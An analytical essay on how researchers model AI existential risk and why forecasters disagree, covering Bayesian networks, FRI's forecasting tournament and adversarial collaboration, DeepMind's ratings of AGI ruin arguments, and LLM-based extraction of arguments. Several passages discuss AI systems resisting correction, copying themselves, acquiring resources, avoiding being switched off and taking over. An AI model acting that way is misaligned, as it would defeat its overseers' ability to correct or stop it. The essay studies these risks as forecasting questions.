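The contributions add up to about 20%, which is Hana's overall risk estimate. More than half of that comes from sudden progress without a visible accident, though she thinks this combination is only 24% likely.

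Hana can also use the network to update her estimate after a visible accident. Only the two "Yes" rows remain, and the risk falls to about 8% (4.25 ÷ 55), partly because the accident frightens developers and partly because accidents are a sign of gradual progress. An equally frightening but staged accident would not be evidence about the speed of progress, so her estimate would fall only to 12.5%.

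Suppose Ivan agrees with all of Hana's numbers except that he thinks sudden progress is 80% likely. His estimate of the risk is then 39%. After a real accident it falls to 18%, so the gap between their estimates shrinks from 18 points to 11. A network can therefore show in advance which events would bring two people's estimates closer, provided they agree on its structure.

### Newer models of AI risk

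Recent risk modelling borrows methods from industries such as nuclear power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes fault trees, which use "AND" for causes that must occur together and "OR" for alternatives, so they can include routes that a single chain leaves out. Event trees instead trace the possible consequences of an initial failure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines such scenarios with estimates of the harm each would do, so that a regulator can compare the result with a level of risk it has decided to accept.

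The most detailed estimates are for misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks to estimate how likely an AI-assisted cyberattack is to succeed and the yearly cost of such attacks. The estimates depend partly on a model's scores on tests of hacking ability, so they can change when a better model comes out. When an attacker needs several techniques to complete a stage, the network multiplies their probabilities, much as Carlsmith did. This simplification works for the overall chance of success, but it prevents the network from showing how success at one stage changes the odds at another.

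Models of loss of control are less developed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path to a sudden loss of control and notes that few concrete models of this danger exist. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that looks for failures in how people and machines control a system, instead of assuming that accidents come from a single chain of broken parts. Engineers mostly use it to find hazards, not to calculate their probabilities.

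Philosophers have proposed a model in which humanity survives if any one of several layers of protection holds. Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the layers are related, so someone with no reason to favour any outcome should put the risk higher than the model first suggests. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, where there may be no sound basis for a probability. Forecasters have compared AI catastrophe to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* similarly argues that none of these comparisons can be used to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

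MTAIR's software lets users combine Carlsmith's chain with such comparisons, including the record of past predictions of doom and the way new species displace old ones. Users choose how much weight each gets, so anyone who rejects the comparisons can give them almost none. The team hoped that explicit models would help opponents agree. One had done so in a dispute over old oil platforms off California, where 20 of 22 organisations ended up supporting the same plan, though they were arguing about structures that already existed.

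The economist Tyler Cowen complained that he could find no mathematical model of how AI would end the world. One reply in the discussion of *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* was that researchers can model technical questions, such as when AI will reach a given level of ability, but have to rely on war games and expert judgement for political ones, such as whether two countries will go to war over Taiwan. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most on whether people would stop AI systems that had already done enormous damage, and that step is partly a political question.

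## Can people who disagree find out why by forecasting together?

Comparing two people's risk models shows which step they disagree about, but not whether discussing it would bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested this twice, with a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to explain their views.

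Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The medians for an AI-caused catastrophe more broadly were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the other extinction risks, but the gap was much wider for AI. That gap narrowed only a little after the two groups had worked together for months.

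The two groups often agreed about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, a small difference compared with the eightfold gap between their estimates of extinction risk.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored well above the forecasts on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The median expert on the institute's later panel also underestimated AI progress.

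These errors are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI, but a much weaker reason to distrust their forecasts about extinction. Someone can underestimate how fast models learn mathematics and still be right that those models won't kill everyone.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers suspected that the two groups hadn't properly engaged with each other. Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise.

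FRI ran its second project in April and May 2023, partly in response to these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposed views try to describe each other's positions fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's views. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the project.

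The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two tried to summarise each other's views, then looked for cruxes together.

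Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition of catastrophe was much narrower than in most of the surveys of safety researchers. It required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future where AI systems rule over a large, comfortable human population wouldn't count.

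| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group's mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. It looks more persistent when measured by the evidence needed to close it. At the start, the median sceptic would have needed evidence about 330 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one to reach the concerned group's median. By the end, that ratio was still about 210.

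Discussion may not have caused even this much movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from extinction to AI takeover, so that person's overall worry may not have changed. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

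The camps might have disagreed only about whether a few people would survive, so the organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 32% and 1%, which is closer but still far apart.

### How much is a crux worth?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their risk estimate if it did. The organisers then calculated what each participant's estimate would be if it didn't.

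They ranked the questions with two measures. One was value of information, the expected shift in a single person's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it with logarithms instead of percentage points, to give more weight to changes between very small probabilities. If *C* is the crux and *U* is the catastrophe, this formula reproduces their published figures:

VOI = P(*C*) × K[P(*U* if *C*), P(*U*)] + P(not *C*) × K[P(*U* if not *C*), P(*U*)]

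K measures the move from an old probability *q* to a new one *p*, using logarithms to base 10:

K[*p*, *q*] = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The question that did best at bringing the camps together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can do three things outside a test environment: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off. The report calls the participants by aliases. Yael, who was concerned, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of METR reaching this conclusion at 31.5%. Yael's estimate of the risk would rise to 30.5% if METR reached it (K = 0.0066) and fall to 19.4% if it didn't (K = 0.0016).

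VOI = 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.0032

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.234 to Yael, the maximum for any answer. The METR question is worth 1.35% of that. For Blake, a sceptic whose estimate would move only from 0.20% to 0.22% or 0.196%, depending on the answer, the question is worth about 0.01% of the maximum.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The formula only partly reflects this view. It reduces the second move's advantage from thirtyfold in percentage points to about ninefold in score, but still scores it higher.

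The other measure, value of discrimination, is how much two people would expect an answer to narrow the gap between them. For estimates *p* and *q*, the formula for their disagreement simplifies to

D = (*p* − *q*) × log(odds of *p* ÷ odds of *q*)

We calculate D today and for each possible answer to the crux. We then weight the answers by the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is a compromise between their forecasts. Blake gave METR's finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, so the compromise is about 22%.

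| | Weight | Blake | Yael | Gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 0.493 |
| METR finds these abilities | 22% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 0.696 |
| METR does not | 78% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.401 |

The weighted average of the last two values of D is 0.466, so the answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement (5.35% before rounding). Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a gap of 21.48 points. Averaging the gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, which would bring the pair one point closer.

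All of the expected convergence comes from giving weight to Blake's view that METR's finding is less likely than Yael thinks. Yael can't expect her own estimate to fall on average, because then she should have lowered it already. Weighted by her own probabilities, her two possible estimates average to her current 22.9 (31.5% of 30.5 plus 68.5% of 19.4). Since Blake hardly moves either way, she should expect the gap to stay the same size.

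The measure can therefore be large when two people make very different predictions about the crux itself. Flint, a sceptic, gave METR's finding a 1% chance, while Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%. The same question would remove 23% of their disagreement.

### What the cruxes revealed

Here are each group's median answers to seven of the questions. The last column is the share of disagreement that the answer would remove for the median pair, and a negative number means the pair would move further apart.

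| By 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% | 5.4% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters' median extinction risk reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% | 0.6% |
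| US law requires testing before AI deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.0% |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% / 5% | 10% / 26% | 0.05% / 0.11% | −1.6% |
| Alignment has an agreed theoretical solution | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −2.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −10.3% |

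A disagreement isn't always a crux. The concerned group thought a testing law was eight times as likely as the sceptics did, but the median person in each camp wouldn't change their risk estimate whether or not one passed. The question about faster economic growth in the United States was equally uninformative.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, each camp would learn most from one about its own side. The sceptics' most valuable question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether the alignment researchers would become less worried. Most sceptics wouldn't change their views at all if the alignment researchers changed theirs. One explained that these researchers hadn't persuaded them, and that it would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds. This pattern could arise without tribal loyalty, because when someone whose judgement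 you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too.

Apart from those questions, the sceptics would learn most from news about lethal technology and visible power-seeking by AI systems, while the concerned group would learn most from news about alignment, so evidence chosen to persuade one group could easily fail to persuade the other.

No single question explained much. Learning the answer to their own best question would give the median concerned participant only 5%, and the median sceptic only 10%, of the value they would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. These figures may be too high, because each person's best question was the one with the highest of 37 rough estimates, and the highest estimate tends to be too high by chance.

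The numbers are rough. Participants twice considered whether AI would cause two separate disasters, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, below the group's usual estimate. One person in the group said 90% and another said 6%. The group disagreed about whether it mattered more that disasters could be a sign that AI is out of control or that they could frighten governments into acting.

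The two groups were similarly divided over explosive economic growth, meaning worldwide growth above 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four expected no effect. Some argued that people could get that much work out of AI only if they had learned to control it.

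### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These disasters included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10, all caused by AI or its misuse.

| At least one of these happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
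| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The medians don't add up to exactly 100%, but they imply that the concerned group saw about a 40% chance of such a disaster within a thousand years and the sceptics about 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from a careers charity, highlighted this as a sign that even some sceptics take the danger seriously. Several sceptics said the same, and one called a 1% risk high.

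This question counts more kinds of disaster and also extends the deadline, and the two changes have different effects. For the original catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics', a gap of 20 percentage points. Counting more kinds of disaster by the same deadline cuts the ratio to about five but widens the gap to 27 points. Extending the deadline as well cuts the ratio to 1.3 and narrows the gap to 10 points. The two groups still disagree widely about whether people alive today are likely to see the worst outcome.

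Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics thought that robots would lag behind, that many important tasks would still need people, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

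### Two ways of thinking about the future

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that part of the disagreement isn't about AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought a long series of things would have to go wrong for humans to go extinct. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought survival would require a long series of things to go right. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

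The report also describes the concerned group as more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

Another reader thought the difference might come from the positions themselves. A person who expects no catastrophe can point out that none has ever happened, while a person who expects one has to explain why the future will be different, which takes theory. A third reader agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned camp, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason to make them. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to find out by giving the same people forecasting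 questions on unrelated subjects where theory and precedent point in opposite directions.

### Why did so few people move?

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. In a survey after the project, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But a reader pointed out that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Listing an argument is also easier than seeing why someone finds it convincing.

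A simpler possibility is that nobody learned much. Participants exchanged arguments, many of them familiar, and had no new experiment to look at. Scholars in adversarial collaborations in other fields often run studies together. Even then, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% said beliefs had shifted, while 24% said they hadn't and 41% said it was complicated.

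Weak evidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the conditional forecasts most of the disagreement remains even after a finding that both camps consider alarming. The median sceptic expected their estimate to rise tenfold if METR found the dangerous abilities, but only to 1%, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the two camps picture different events. A sceptic may imagine a model that barely meets the criteria, while a concerned participant imagines one that is already evading its developers.

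That leaves very different starting beliefs, and the study can't show whether people hold them stubbornly or with good reason. A person with good grounds for 0.1% should need a great deal of evidence to reach 20%. It is also unclear how firmly anyone holds a figure like 0.1%, because estimates of small probabilities depend so much on the format of the question.

The 2030 deadline probably also limited how much of the disagreement the cruxes could explain. If the camps mainly disagree about how quickly AI will gain power after it matches human abilities, events before that point may reveal little. The gap between 2045 and 2450 fits this explanation, but the one crux with a later deadline, explosive growth by 2070, would have moved the median pair further apart. A better test would use several cruxes for each decade.

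The effect of selection is the hardest to judge. The organisers deliberately chose people from opposite ends of the range of opinion, so the results don't show how someone who puts the risk at 5% would respond to the same eight weeks. The tournament had a much broader group of participants and also produced little convergence, which suggests that the 22 participants' views didn't stay apart only because they were unusually stubborn. But the tournament's participants had less intensive contact, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Isolating it would take a version with randomly chosen participants. If half of them forecast alone, the study would also separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the news.

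### Waiting for 2030

Most of the cruxes have a deadline of 2030. A positive answer to METR's question could come sooner, but people may disagree about whether it has. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong asked what avoiding deactivation would involve. The bar is fairly low if copies of a model only have to restart one another, but breaking into secure private computing clusters and running there would take a team of human engineers.

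People may also not react as they predicted. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because governments had started taking notice. Surveying the same 22 people again after the forecasting questions resolve would show whether the sceptics become more worried after a dangerous demonstration, and whether the concerned group becomes less worried if none appears.

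## Can cruxes be read out of what researchers have written?

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration took most participants dozens of hours, which few prominent researchers could spare. But many have already explained their views in essays and interviews, so others can analyze those arguments and look for where they diverge without surveying anyone. People have done this by hand, and some now use language models.

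### Eight opinions of one list

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to end in disaster. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated each from "agree" to "disagree", and Krakovna summarised the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). She listed nine arguments with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and 16 that divided the team most. Here are some from each group.

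| Argument (shortened) | Team's view | A comment or objection from the team |
|---|---|---|
| An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over | Agreed | It might use human institutions to do so |
| Training a system on a simple goal doesn't make it pursue that goal | Agreed | Training still pushes it in that direction |
| An AI that pursues outcomes will naturally resist correction | Agreed | Developers may be able to avoid building pure outcome-seekers |
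| Someone must use AGI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one | Disagreed | The danger could end without one drastic move by a few people |
| A world that survives would already have a plan | Disagreed | Many surviving worlds may not have one |
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Split | Cooperation between Western companies might buy enough time |
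| Weak AI systems can't end the danger | Split | They might help people cooperate |
| No plan that people can check is powerful enough to save the world | Split | Checking a plan is easier than producing it |

Several of the splits have the same source. One person agreed that weak AI isn't enough, but only if the world can't cooperate. Another agreed that ending the danger requires an AI capable of killing everyone, but only if weak AI isn't enough. Someone who expects cooperation to work can therefore reject all three arguments because of that one belief, so counting the arguments separately would exaggerate how much the team disagreed. Krakovna's list of cruxes accordingly includes whether global cooperation is so difficult that AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work.

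Krakovna pointed out a flaw in the ratings. People often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk. For example, Yudkowsky argued that discovering that a model is planning to kill us wouldn't tell us how to build a more powerful one that isn't planning to. Four commenters mostly agreed, but one added that such a discovery would massively change the debate about AI risk. Krakovna thought separate ratings for each statement and its implications would have been better.

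The published tables also sort each row from agreement to disagreement, so a column doesn't represent one person. Readers can't tell whether the same people were pessimistic about every argument, which matters for understanding how the arguments combine.

A researcher can accept many of the premises without accepting the conclusion. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will have catastrophically wrong goals by default. He still finds it plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

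In a later review of her post, Krakovna guessed that the team's opinions had stayed much the same or moved towards disagreement with Yudkowsky. She had become somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation, and thought the language models of around 2023 showed surprisingly little tendency to pursue outcomes, given how capable they were. She had also hoped other groups would repeat the exercise, but apparently none had.

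### Two opposed forecasts

In 2025 two groups of authors compared their own published views, whereas the DeepMind team had interpreted someone else's list. *AI 2027* describes a future in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

At a workshop in July 2025, one author from each side and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until they thought it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

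The statement has 11 shared points, about half of them on how AI will develop and the rest mostly on policy. Disagreements remain beneath many of these points. "Strong AGI" here means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Shared view | *AI 2027* authors | *AI as Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research | High scores don't show that a job is easy to automate |
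| Strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology | It will more likely than not arrive by then | It would need slow feedback from the real world |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Something far more important will quickly follow | Adoption will limit the pace, as with earlier technologies |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Strong AGI will defeat other methods of control | Other methods of control will help manage AI's effects |
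| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Automating AI research could cause an explosion | Outside bottlenecks will probably prevent one |

All five authors also thought that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors, whose median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035, only barely agreed. None of the five would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

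Because of these shared expectations, events before strong AGI may reveal little about which side is right, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's cruxes for 2030. The authors said they were working on measures that could distinguish the two futures earlier. One reader thought the two sides disagreed about whether the main bottleneck is AI's own abilities or the outside world. They asked the *AI 2027* authors whether progress would still take off if AI did 60–70% of AI research tasks but people had to supply the ideas. That might be a useful crux, because researchers could test it before strong AGI exists.

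In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The joint statement isn't a middle ground, since each side kept its view of the long run. Its policy points, such as support for independent audits, are about as broad as the statements in the 2023 survey of best practices.

### What do podcast guests disagree about?

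Comparing hundreds of texts by hand is impractical. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent figures in AI. The episodes run from 2018 to April 2025 and have 408 speakers.

GPT-4.1 first divided each conversation by topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then worked separately on each part, summarising what each speaker said about AI and breaking it into conclusions and supporting premises. They labelled each premise as factual, forecast, causal, definitional or moral, and recorded whether the speaker had stated it or left it unstated although the argument needed it. GPT-4.1 then compared their answers and produced a final version. About 96% of the arguments relied on at least one unstated premise.

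The models found 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, 82 of them about existential risk. Of these 82, 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. Pairing every pessimistic conclusion with every optimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, and the models classified 1,072 of them as real conflicts. For each conflicting pair, they searched for the "root divergence", the earliest conflict between premises that didn't depend on another conflict.

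The table compares each premise type's share of root divergences with its share of all premises. If a conflict were equally likely to start at any premise, the first two columns would match.

| Type of premise | Share of root divergences | Share of all premises | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.9% | 28.0% | 1.3 |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 15.1% | 1.8 |
| Factual | 18.8% | 38.1% | 0.5 |
| Definitional | 17.3% | 3.7% | 4.7 |
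| Moral | 1.2% | 15.1% | 0.1 |

Koçak and colleagues conclude that disputes about existential risk come mainly from different beliefs about causes and different forecasts, and hardly ever from different values. Causal premises are the most common root of disagreement, but definitions are the root far more often relative to how rarely they appear. Some of these speakers may be using the same words for different things, which is easier to fix than a disagreement about causes.

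The excess of causal divergences is small enough that the language models could have produced it. An earlier study by two of the three researchers and a colleague found that such models identified the sources of a conflict nearly as well as people did, but attributed conflicts to causal beliefs too often.

The near-absence of moral disagreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the models supplied them. In the argument of Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent pessimist, the added premises include "humanity being destroyed is bad", which no optimist would dispute. The speakers also mostly discussed whether a catastrophe will happen. Differences in values would matter more in a discussion of how long to delay AI, and what benefits to give up, to prevent a catastrophe.

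The labels can be hard to defend. When the models compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, they traced the disagreement to a conflict between LeCun's claim that design can control AI behaviour and Yampolskiy's claim that AGI or superintelligence cannot be controlled, and they labelled that conflict factual. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so Yampolskiy's claim is at least partly a forecast, and his reasons for it are partly causal. Another reader could reasonably have chosen any of the three labels.

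The three models gave the same answer at least 75% of the time on every task, but models trained on similar text can agree on the same mistake. Errors can also accumulate across steps. If summarising, extracting premises, labelling them and finding the root were each independently right 90% of the time, all four would be right only 66% of the time. To check the final labels, people could identify the root divergence in a random sample of pairs without seeing the models' answers.

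The large number of pairs also makes the result look more certain than it is. All 1,118 pairs come from 69 conclusions, and each optimistic conclusion appears in 43 of them. If the models misread one of these, the same mistake can appear in all 43 pairs. The significance test treats the pairs as independent observations, so its very small p-value means little. The counts also don't quite match, since 36.9% of 1,072 is 395, but the paper's later analysis refers to 518 causal root divergences.

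In that later analysis, Koçak and colleagues sort the causal disagreements into 63 questions and 12 themes. They see the same contrast in all of them, between people who view AI as something we design and people who view it as something that emerges in ways we can't foresee. They think experiments could settle a few of the questions, such as the effects of regulation, but not whether danger is inherent in advanced AI. Field found a similar contrast between "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" in a survey of AI experts. The division is more believable because two very different methods led to much the same result, though in both cases researchers chose how to summarise the beliefs.

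The pattern differed for jobs. In 39 conflicting pairs about employment, 59% of root divergences were causal, twice the base rate. Most of these were about whether earlier technologies are a good guide to how AI will affect work. Historical and economic research can help with that question, so this dispute may be easier to narrow than the one about extinction.

### From an essay to a Bayesian network

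Koçak and colleagues' method shows where two arguments diverge, but not how likely each writer thinks the outcome is. Valentin Jakob Meyer tried to extract those probabilities as well in his thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025). His system, AMTAIR, automates the kind of modelling that the MTAIR team did by hand.

His chapter *AMTAIR* describes how it works:

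1. The software converts a document to plain text and picks out the parts that contain arguments.
2. A language model lists the claims and which ones influence which, in a format called ArgDown.
3. The software turns each link into questions, such as "How likely is catastrophe if AI systems seek power?"
4. A language model answers them from the text, and the software adds the numbers to the structure in a format called BayesDown.
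5. The software builds a Bayesian network and displays it as an interactive diagram.

A person can correct the structure before the model adds any numbers. It makes sense to check then, because a missing claim is a different kind of mistake from a slightly wrong probability.

In one of Meyer's illustrations, catastrophe has a 65% probability if AI systems seek power, 0.1% if they don't, and 10% overall. These numbers are consistent only if power-seeking is about 15% likely. If the writer elsewhere called power-seeking "more likely than not", the network would show a contradiction that readers of the essay could easily miss.

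The hardest step is turning words into numbers. Meyer demonstrates the system on a standard textbook example about wet grass, which includes "when it rains, we usually don't run the sprinkler". The system gives the sprinkler a 1% chance of running in the rain. But someone who says "usually" might mean 80% of the time, which would make the chance 20%. An essay on AI risk may contain dozens of words as vague as that.

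Many of the probabilities the network needs aren't in the text. A claim that depends on three yes-or-no claims needs eight, and few writers supply that many. The system fills the gaps by assuming as little as possible, which for a yes-or-no claim with no other information means 50%. If a writer describes a path to catastrophe without numbers, the network puts the risk at 12.5% when the language model finds three steps and at about 3% when it finds five. Neither figure reflects the writer's opinion. Meyer calls such estimates conservative, but leaving the gaps visible would be safer.

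Meyer tested AMTAIR on Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and says it reduced weeks of work to minutes. The report is a fairly easy test, because Carlsmith lists his premises and gives a probability for each. A second paper, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, covers how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Meyer's appendix *Bucknall Case Study* describes extracting that paper's argument by hand to see where human judgement is essential.

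These tests don't establish how accurate the system is. In *Conclusion*, Meyer presents a framework for measuring accuracy against experts' own annotations, but he calls the existing validation preliminary and leaves a comprehensive one for future work. The Carlsmith test is therefore better evidence that the software can produce a network than that the network is accurate.

The thesis also shows how easily a restated argument can go wrong. Its background chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, attributes six premises to Carlsmith, with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These aren't the figures in his report, and they multiply to 6.4%, not the 5% the chapter gives. The list didn't come from the Carlsmith test, but a similar error in an extracted network would look just as plausible.

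In *Discussion*, Meyer responds to the objection about errors by arguing that a partly accurate model is better than conflicting assumptions that nobody has written down, and that failed extractions often reveal ambiguities in the original. This is a good argument for using the system to produce a first draft that someone who knows the text then corrects, but it doesn't justify using uncorrected networks to compare researchers' risk estimates.

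### Is a divergence in print a crux?

The main advantage of working from texts is that nobody has to agree to take part. Analysts can include people who refuse to answer surveys, as Hubert Dreyfus did, and can compare what someone wrote in 2018 and in 2025 without relying on that person's memory.

Reading cruxes out of published work leaves out people who publish little and counts prolific ones many times. In Koçak and colleagues' comparison, a speaker with one pessimistic conclusion contributes at most 26 pairs, and a speaker with three contributes up to 78. Giving each speaker equal weight would correct the overcounting but would still leave out researchers whom podcasts never invite. About 88% of the speakers who discussed AI risk were men, and more than 60% were academics or technology executives.

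Published arguments may also differ from the reasons people hold their views. A podcast guest chooses arguments that listeners can follow, and an employee may leave out what the company would dislike. Koçak and colleagues assume only that speakers are trying to be coherent, not that they are sincere. Even sincere writers leave things out. For example, the 2019 map omits one of Shah's own main reasons for optimism.

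The most important limit is that a root divergence need not be a crux. LeCun gave several reasons for rejecting extinction scenarios, including that AI will develop gradually and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. If he became convinced that people can't reliably control AI by design, he might still think extinction very unlikely for those other reasons. The text shows where his argument first conflicts with Yampolskiy's, but not how much his credence would change if he gave up that premise.

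Finding that out requires asking him, though the questions can be much shorter than a survey. An analyst could send each author the extracted argument and ask whether it is accurate, what is missing, and what their risk estimate would be if the disputed premise were false. In the joint statement, each side did the first two parts for itself and could correct how the other described it. Language models could prepare hundreds of such summaries cheaply, and researchers would need only a few minutes to correct them.
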